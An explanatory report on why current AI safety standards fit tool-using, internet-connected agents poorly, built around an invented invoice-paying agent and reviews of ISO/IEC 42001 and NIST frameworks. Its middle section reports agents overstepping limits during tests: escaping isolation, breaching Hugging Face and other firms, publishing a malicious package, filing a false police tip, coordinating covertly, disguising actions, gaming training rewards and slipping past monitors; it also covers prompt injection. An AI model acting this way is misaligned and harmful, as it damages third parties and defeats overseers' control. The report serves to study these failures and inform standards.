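# Gaps in safety standards for AI systems that use tools and the internet

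## What changes when an AI model can use tools and the internet, and what is a safety standard?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, with little human approval. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface. An agent is a connected agent if its tools reach the internet or systems outside the control of its operator, the company that runs it. A connected agent's mistakes can affect third parties, meaning people and organisations that neither built nor deployed it. A safety standard sets out what a system, or the organisation behind it, must do to count as acceptably safe. Much of the existing work on AI developed around systems that give a person a prediction, a ranking or a paragraph and leave the person to decide what to do with it.

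Official definitions of an agent are close to this one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence and implies no particular level of capability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term.

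### One cycle of an agent

A language model produces text and nothing else. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the developer of the Claude models puts it bluntly: "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software executes it. That other software is the harness: it passes information to the model, executes the tool calls and applies limits. One cycle goes like this:

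1. The operator sets a goal, say "pay the invoices that came in today". The harness combines the goal with standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a description and the arguments it accepts, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model generates output. If the task needs something from outside, the output contains a tool call: the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "open attachment" and the number of an email.
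3. The harness checks the call against whatever limits the operator has set, and executes it.
4. The harness adds the result (here, the text of an invoice) to the record of everything so far and sends the longer record back to the model.
5. The model generates again. The new output may contain another tool call, or several, and then the cycle repeats. If it contains a final answer, the run ends.

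OpenAI's guide for its own models describes the same round trip, repeated for as many tool calls as the task requires.

Step 3 is where software other than the model can still stop a bad action. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, points out that a harness with no cap on the number of rounds can loop forever, and one with no permission check lets destructive actions through. But the operator does not always control step 3. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and the model can go through several rounds there before the operator's software receives anything. By then the searches have usually happened, so an operator whose checks are all in its own software has not checked those calls in advance.

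Step 4 matters because the text of a stranger's invoice is now in the same input as the operator's instructions.

(The word "harness" is not quite settled. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses it for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates. Liu uses it for the whole runtime layer between the model's output and the outside world, which is the more useful sense here, because credentials, permission checks and logs all live in that layer.)

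### An invoice agent

Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has four tools: one opens messages and attachments in the company's invoice mailbox, one searches the web and fetches pages, one reads and edits the supplier list in the accounting software, and one sends payments through the bank's interface. Three need a credential, so the harness holds a login for the mailbox, an account in the accounting software and a key from the bank. The agent's job is to read each invoice, look up the supplier on the web, compare the details with the supplier list and pay.

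Many outsiders have a stake in how well this goes. A supplier's payment may go to someone else, perhaps a firm with a similar name, and the bank that executes the order may have to deal with the dispute. People whose names and account numbers appear in the invoices have an interest in where that text is sent, and the owners of the websites receive visits from software they know nothing about.

The invoice agent in this example is invented, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists finance agents that do the same job among common deployments: they extract data from PDFs, validate it against purchase orders, route it for approval and trigger payment. Microsoft sells a similar agent with more safeguards. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, matches the vendor and prepares a draft, but never posts an invoice without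 a person's approval. It works under its own user identity, so the audit trail separates its actions from those of the staff. When it creates a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until somebody releases it, and Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* notes that companies usually phone the supplier's finance department before they approve a bank account. The invoice agent in this example pays without any of these checks.

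### Five properties that matter for a standard

The invoice agent differs from a chatbot in five ways. It takes actions as well as answering questions, it reads text written by strangers, and it uses somebody's authority. Some of its actions cannot be undone, and its tools and surroundings change after anyone has assessed it.

If a chatbot misreads a decimal point and turns 1,400 euros into 14,000, the clerk reading its answer may notice, but an invoice agent that makes the same mistake sends the money. A model can also refuse to describe a harmful act and still make the tool call that performs it. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources, cites research in which refusals in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls.

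Anyone who knows the mailbox address or has a website that the agent might visit can put text in front of the model. This allows prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Microsoft recommends that customers keep the monitored mailbox internal and have employees forward the invoices, so that a person sees each one first and can spot fraud. This is sensible advice for a mailbox, but it does not help with the web lookup, which is meant to read text written by strangers.

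The bank receives a payment order with a valid key, but it cannot tell from the key whether the finance director, a script or a model's misreading of a PDF produced the order. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that, with agents, accountability no longer rests on a single click, command or moment of authorisation. In the invoice example, the company gave its authority once, in general terms, perhaps months before the disputed payment.

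A mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse, whereas a bad draft can be deleted in a minute, and a mistaken transfer can happen without fraud. Suppose the connection drops after the bank has accepted a payment but before the confirmation reaches the harness. If the harness simply tries again, it pays twice. Liu recommends designing tools that change shared state so that a repeated call has no second effect, and more generally making such actions reversible and interruptible. This is only partly possible for payments, because software can catch the duplicate but cannot recover money that the recipient has withdrawn.

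An agent can change after it has been assessed, and this is probably the property that fits least well with the ordinary idea of an approved product. Many agents read "skill files", plain text that describes how to do a job, and Liu notes that editing such a file changes the agent's behaviour without any retraining of the model. With OpenAI's newer models, an operator can also defer tools, so that the model searches for them and loads them in the middle of a run. When a deployed agent's behaviour changes after assessment because of memory, new tools or new combinations of tools, this is usually called behavioural drift. The software around the model can also make a large difference. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, an early model, raised its accuracy on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%. That is an old model on one benchmark, so nobody should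 expect the same jump today, but an assessor who had looked only at the model would have missed the difference, because the model itself was the same both times.

### The kinds of instrument, and what force each has

People say "standard" for several things that differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
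| Law | Legislatures, such as the EU's for the AI Act | Duties of named actors | Binding; regulators and courts enforce it |
| Voluntary framework | NIST and other agencies, industry bodies | Recommended practices | None by itself |
| Management-system standard | Mostly ISO/IEC | How an organisation runs its processes | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Product standard | ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI, industry bodies | What a given product must do or withstand | Voluntary; in the EU it can support a legal presumption |
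| Test method | The same bodies, and research groups | How to measure a property | None until another instrument calls for the test |
| Certificate | An independent certification body | A finding that an organisation or product met stated requirements | Depends on who asks for it |
| Safety case | The developer or operator | An argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Depends on whether a regulator or customer demands one |

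ISO and the IEC are international organisations whose members represent national standards work, and they publish AI standards jointly. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. ETSI, the third European body, comes from telecommunications and also writes cybersecurity standards. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency but not a regulator, and it wants industry to take the lead on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, lists three lines of work: industry-led agent standards, community-led open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Industry bodies also publish documents, such as the list of the top ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a software-security community. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation looks after the Model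 Context Protocol, which Anthropic created as a common way to connect models to tools. Such a protocol is also a standard, but its main purpose is to let software exchange information, and two agents can follow it fully and still make bad decisions.

None of these bodies can make law. Their documents gain force when a statute refers to them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court uses them as a measure of reasonable care. The EU has the most formal process, in which the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn a law's general requirements into specifications. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but this usually means more work and less certainty. The standards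 for the AI Act were still behind schedule in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that, of the main standards, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity had not entered theirs, and CEN-CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. ETSI, meanwhile, was drafting seventeen standards for products such as browsers, routers and operating systems under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

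A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, would show the invoice agent's bank that an auditor had found the company's processes in order, but not whether the agent pays forged invoices. For that the bank would want a test method, and there are few. ISO/IEC 4213, one of the supporting standards that Nannini and colleagues list, covers performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, all of which produce an output for somebody to use. Anthropic, which itself sells agents, wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection; companies use their own methods and nobody independent verifies the results.

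A safety case would come closest to answering the bank's question, because it has to cover this agent in this setting. It might include the argument that no single error can cost more than 5,000 euros because the bank itself rejects larger orders under that key, with test records as evidence. Britain requires such documents from the operators of offshore oil installations. However, the party with the most to gain from approval writes the safety case, so its reliability depends heavily on who reviews it.

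### Assumptions under strain

Tang and Saadé describe existing governance as built for human users, discrete transactions and relatively static software. Nannini and colleagues find a similar complaint in the legal literature on the AI Act: the law presupposes discrete artefacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles. Both papers reason from documents and, in Tang and Saadé's case, from interviews and workshops (with funding from Microsoft). Neither counts failures, so for now these are claims about where rules might break. Applied to the invoice agent, they come down to five assumptions:

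- There is a fixed product. Somebody can examine a version, approve it and expect the approved thing to be the thing in use next month, after a new skill file and two new tools.
- There is a known user. A person with an account gives an order, and the bank or website at the other end can tell whose order it is.
- The environment has bounds. The assessor can list what the system will meet, although the agent reads whatever arrives in the mailbox and whatever the search returns.
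- A person checks the output before it has any effect. Microsoft's product keeps this assumption true by stopping at a draft, and the invoice agent gives it up at the first payment.
- The duty begins at release, when a supplier puts a product on the market. Yet an agent with live tools can reach outside systems while its developer is still training or testing it. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October 2026 practices mainly for that period. Their definition of a control incident, a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits on task scope or human oversight, covers development and evaluation as well as use, and unauthorised financial transactions are among their examples. The practices are voluntary.

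## What have connected agents done beyond what they were asked or allowed to do?

Nearly all the well-documented cases from 2026 happened while developers or government testers were training models or testing their abilities. In the worst of them, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Others were much milder. In one, an agent sent a made-up tip about a murder through a police website. The cases differ most in how the agent got online. OpenAI's agents had no permitted route to the internet and created one. Several Claude models had a connection that their testers didn't know about. In most of the remaining cases, the agent was allowed online but did something there that nobody had asked for.

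### Agents that broke out of isolation

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in closed containers without direct internet access and got the software packages they needed from an internal store. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and an unreleased research model trained for persistence and for cooperation between agents. The research model did most of what followed.

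The agents in this episode first gained access to the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that serve its datasets), took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a release. They used someone's account at another, unnamed company for storage and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. They also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though the company found no effect on its customers' data.

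METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that this was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. For the investigation, two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

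Warning signs had appeared for two months. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to get online through the package store and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. It shut the store down, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

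Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the breach. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the internet, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

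### A connection that the testers did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have got online, and reports three incidents. All three began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

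The most serious effects came from Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real one. In four runs, the model failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke into it. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, records were also deleted.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned around 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

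Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a case from January that the review had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

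The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a case similar to Anthropic's, in which a model from Meta hacked a real company during a safety test.

### Agents with permission to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Seven models made 122 attempts at its security challenges in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, 17 of them in runs of Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved sending malicious files to real people. AISI described one sequence of actions by Mythos as its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against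 a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes at length, says the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm. The paper leaves open how far the model understood that its targets were real people.

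The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were smaller and look more like the work of an ordinary office agent. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The limits quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid sending a form.

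The police website treated the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes other cases from the same disclosure. Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Another model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation.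 Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that an agency charges for, once while helping an Anthropic researcher with internal work outside any evaluation.

Wrongly expecting a confirmation page is an ordinary mistake. An invoice agent that made the same mistake at a bank's payment screen would send the money, possibly more than once.

Federal, state and local government sites were among those affected. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language summary, says that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site, and that none were processed. It also mentions OpenAI's earlier disclosure that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce separately recorded a crude, failed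 attack on the Department of Education's site by agents it presumed were linked to OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how much this matters. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". Ghaffary reports for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force spoke of "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions could be accurate, because in the best-known cases a spam filter or an incomplete form limited the damage, rather than the agent's own restraint.

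### Which assumption failed

Anyone who runs a test like these assumes that the barriers will hold (isolation), the agent will keep to its job (task scope), and the environment is set up as described (configuration). They also assume that if something goes wrong, somebody will notice (detection) and promptly tell the people affected (notification).

| Case | Intended limit | Assumption that failed | Time until the operator noticed | Harm found |
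|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | No direct internet access; each agent works alone | Isolation, task scope, detection | 12 days from first internet access to the link with Hugging Face; warning signs from May | Credentials, code and private data taken; third-party accounts misused |
| Claude models in Irregular's exercises, four cases from January on | A simulated network without internet access | Configuration, task scope, detection | About seven months for the earliest | Data taken and records deleted at one company; malicious package ran on 15 systems; other intrusions |
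| AISI's 122 runs, July | The stated challenge; internet access was intended | Task scope | Up to three days | None known |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | A list of forbidden actions that omitted forms | Task scope, detection, notification | 72 days, and nine more before the police heard | False report, stopped by a spam filter |
| Other cases in Anthropic's October report | Practice copies, instructions to stop, paid access | Task scope, configuration, detection | Late September | Minimal, by Anthropic's account |

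Task scope appears in every row, which is probably the table's most useful finding for anyone writing a standard. Stronger isolation would have prevented the incidents in the first two rows, but it is impractical for AISI's test, which needed the internet, and for an invoice agent, which has to look things up.

Most of the delay came from noticing the incidents, which took weeks or months. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic wrote to the companies in its July report three days after identifying the incidents. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened most of these gaps only slightly.

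### The dispute over cause

In July Anthropic gave the more reassuring explanation, that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Its models had been told that there was no internet access and instructed to attack, and the machines they found looked like part of the exercise. There is decent evidence for this explanation. The same partner built all four exercises, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

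The Next Web similarly treats the Claude incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Anthropic made a related point about the British tests, saying in a statement on X that AISI had used "deliberately permissive conditions" and set no specific restrictions on how the models should use the internet (CNN, 2026).

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about its own cases, mainly because of an experiment on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the run and edited the evidence to make the signs of a real network clearer. The model then mentioned possible real-world harm more often, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the history of the run, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that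 the system was real. So the model's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have come from its effort to finish the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and names recklessness as the other fault.

The same assessment reports that the newest of the three models kept attacking in most of the reruns, which undercuts a hopeful remark from July that it had stopped by itself. Anthropic also built an imitation of the Mythos 5 scenario. In that imitation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

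OpenAI reviewed records of the research model's training runs and found cases in which the model was rewarded for going beyond what it was allowed to do. In one, the agent was supposed to recreate a program without access to the original, but it obtained and copied the original and received full credit. In another, it gave itself complete control of its machine to change the time on a post, because the interface offered no way to do so. OpenAI found that, over one of the training runs, probing of this kind became more frequent and forbidden communication between agents became more serious. Part of the training also took place while the loophole in the package store was open, so the model could practise exploiting it.

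Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those probably have no solution. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The longer an agent was allowed to work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the board. An invoice agent would often meet impossible tasks, such as paying an invoice that has no account number when the supplier's website is down. A model that has learned never to give up might take an account number from a source it shouldn't use.

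Anthropic looked for something similar in its own training and did not find it. Biased reasoning appeared in its training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Additional alignment training reduced the behaviour. The two investigations looked at different behaviours with different methods, so they do not contradict each other, but OpenAI's finding can't be assumed to explain every case.

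OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for the solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. If METR is right, keeping leaked answers off the internet would not have removed the motive. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

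Configuration explains how the Claude models got online, and it may fully explain a few minor cases, such as the practice form that failed to load. It does not explain what happened at OpenAI, where agents defeated existing controls, or at AISI, where the settings were as intended. The models' learned persistence explains those cases better. At AISI, 17 of the 19 actions occurred in runs of one model, which also supports this explanation, though a fair comparison would need the number of attempts each model made.

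### How far the record goes

Most of this record comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police published their own accounts, and METR's report comes closest to an outside investigation, but OpenAI restricted it. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which excluded the training incidents in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale instances of an agent disguising what it was doing. METR has signed an agreement with Anthropic for a longer investigation with wider access.

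Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review led to an intrusion (about one in 23,500), while 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about one in 12) included an unsanctioned action. These figures do not give a failure rate. The difference between them is weak evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and counted failed attempts.

Totals depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, gives the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 intrusions separate entries but groups AISI's 19 actions into one. The number of known cases also depends on who has looked for them. Anthropic found its first three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and independent researchers to investigate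 the worst, or at least review the findings.

The security tests ran without the safeguards that customers get in commercial products. OpenAI reports that its production harness and instructions can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The equivalent reviewer for Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents. Both companies ran these tests themselves, after the fact. But a newer Anthropic monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

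## What do the general AI and safety standards require, and where do they stop?

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to have a process for deciding which safeguards its AI systems need, but leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation. A company could hold a certificate covering the AI agent that pays its invoices without having decided which payments need a person's approval, where software blocks forbidden payments, or which records must be kept. The other general documents, from ISO/IEC and NIST, mostly advise on how to carry out parts of this process.

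### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The standard dates from 2023. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged, and a Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), still uses the 2023 text. The Slovenian edition carries the EN prefix of a European standard, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

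For the company with the invoice agent, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company decides which activities its management system covers, works out who has an interest in them, and chooses which of those parties' requirements it will address. The bank and the suppliers would presumably be on the list.
2. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
3. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then assesses what could go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be for the company, for individuals and for society. A separate impact assessment looks at the people affected and has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.
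4. The company picks its controls (the measures that keep a risk in check) and compares them with 38 reference controls in an annex. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which gives reasons for including or leaving out controls. Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.
5. While the agent runs, the company monitors it, audits its own management system at planned intervals and corrects what fails. It repeats the risk assessment when something significant changes.

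The company proves all this mainly with documents, such as the policy, the assessments, the statement of applicability and the monitoring results. To get a certificate, it must have an outside auditor examine them. According to *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba, the auditor first reviews key policies and procedures and evaluates how well the company understands the requirements. In a second stage, the auditor checks whether people follow the procedures. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

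The auditor examines the company's practices as well as its documents. If the company has promised a weekly check and the auditor finds no evidence of one, the auditor will report a nonconformity. But the company itself wrote most of the rules it is audited against.

Suppose the company lists "agent pays the wrong account" as a risk, rates it unlikely and moderately costly, and chooses to control it by comparing payments with supplier statements each month. The finance director accepts the remaining risk. A good auditor will ask how the company arrived at "unlikely". If the answer is reasonable and documented, the company has probably done what the standard requires, even though the agent can pay invoices for a month before anyone checks the payments.

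The standard deals better with change. Its guidance recommends monitoring for shifts in performance and having procedures for changes in what a system does, so adding a payment tool should prompt a new review. A one-line edit to a skill file might not prompt one, because the company decides which changes are significant.

### The guidance around it, and NIST's framework

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk-management method to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for more detail on objectives and sources of risk. The invoice company might use it to assess the effects of heavy automation or a varied environment, both of which ISO/IEC 42001 lists as possible sources of risk.

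ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* covers when to carry out an impact assessment, how to do it and how to document it. In this assessment, the company would record what happens to a small supplier whose payment goes astray. ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is still a draft. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, a European draft on the same subject, contains requirements as well as guidance.

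NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: assigning responsibility (govern), describing the system's setting and the people it may affect (map), testing and tracking the risks (measure), and deciding what to do about them (manage). The Generative AI Profile adds risks that are typical of models that produce text or images, and suggests actions for each. It is more concrete than the ISO/IEC documents and discusses prompt injection, including instructions hidden in material that a system retrieves. The invoice company would find useful advice in it. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, points out that these are only recommendations. There is no certificate or auditor, and a company can adopt as much of the framework as it likes.

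| Document | Type | Evidence it calls for | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements, with certification | Documented processes, decisions and results | 2023 text in force |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk | None for a certificate; supports the risk assessment | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on impact assessment | None for a certificate; supports the impact assessment | Published 2025 |
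| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | None for a certificate | Draft; public enquiry ended 16 February 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Whatever the organisation chooses to keep | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Voluntary supplement | Same | July 2024 |

None of these documents sets requirements specifically for connected agents. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 relies on, does define an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This definition fits a chess program about as well as it fits the invoice agent, and it doesn't mention credentials or tools that reach other people's systems.

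DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment from the German standards institute's catalogue, adds terms for generative AI to the vocabulary. ISO/IEC began work on a further amendment, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, in October 2025, but it is not clear whether it will revise the definition of an agent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has its own project for telecoms networks. In *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*, the ITU admits that its various projects use inconsistent terms, and it aims to finish a common list in the third quarter of 2027. Nannini and colleagues note that the European drafts do not use "agent" as a category.

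ISO/IEC 42001 covers the invoice agent even without a definition of "agent", because the invoice agent is an AI system. But nobody can write a requirement for every agent into a standard until there is agreement on what counts as one.

### Approvals, blocks and records

Under ISO/IEC 42001, management approves the plan for dealing with risk, and the guidance lists "required approvals" among the things an organisation should consider when deciding whether to use a particular AI system. Both approvals happen before the agent pays anything. For oversight during use, the guidance recommends that the organisation decide where in the system's life people should be involved. One option is to have reviewers check the system's outputs, with authority to override its decisions.

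This is sensible advice for a chatbot or a scoring system. For a payment, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer sees the order before or after it reaches the bank, but the guidance does not distinguish between the two. It also leaves the company to decide whether to require a signature for every payment above 2,000 euros, for every new account number, or not at all.

None of the 38 reference controls deals with blocking an individual tool call. The closest is probably the one that requires an organisation to use a system according to its intended uses, but a company could meet it with an instruction to staff or a line in the model's prompt. Another control requires the organisation to document its "tooling resources". The guidance gives algorithms, models and tools in general as examples, so an auditor might well expect the agent's payment tool to be documented, but documenting the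 tool does not block a payment. The security threats listed in the guidance include data poisoning, model theft and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Prompt injection is not listed, although the list is open-ended and a careful company would add it.

A documented limit can still be incomplete. The list of forbidden actions behind the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, omitted forms. An auditor could have confirmed that such a list was written down, approved and in use without noticing the omission, because no outside document states what the list should contain.

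ISO/IEC 42001 is firmer on records. Its control on event logs requires the organisation to decide at which stages to keep them, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests that logs can include the time of each use, the data on which the system operates, and outputs outside the intended range. It recommends keeping logs for as long as the intended use requires, within the organisation's own retention policy. A log could follow all these suggestions and still omit the account number in a tool call, the credential used to make the call, or the name of the person who approved it. If a supplier disputed a payment a year later, the log might show only that the agent had run on the morning of the payment.

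Koch and Wellbrock reach the same conclusion about the ISO and NIST documents in general. They worked from official summaries of the ISO standards because the full texts are not openly accessible, but on these points the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 bears them out. They also propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the system. For one payment by the invoice agent it would contain:

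- whose authority the agent used, and how far that authority went
- which rule allowed the payment, and in which version
- what the supplier list looked like at that moment
- the exact order, with account and amount
- whether a person approved, changed or overrode it
- the bank's reference for the transaction
- a link to the full log of the run

Their example of a purchasing agent shows why a written rule is not enough. The agent reads an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that is no longer approved. The buyer has a list of approved suppliers, but no software checks the order against it when the agent sends it. The record of the order only helps somebody reconstruct what happened afterwards.

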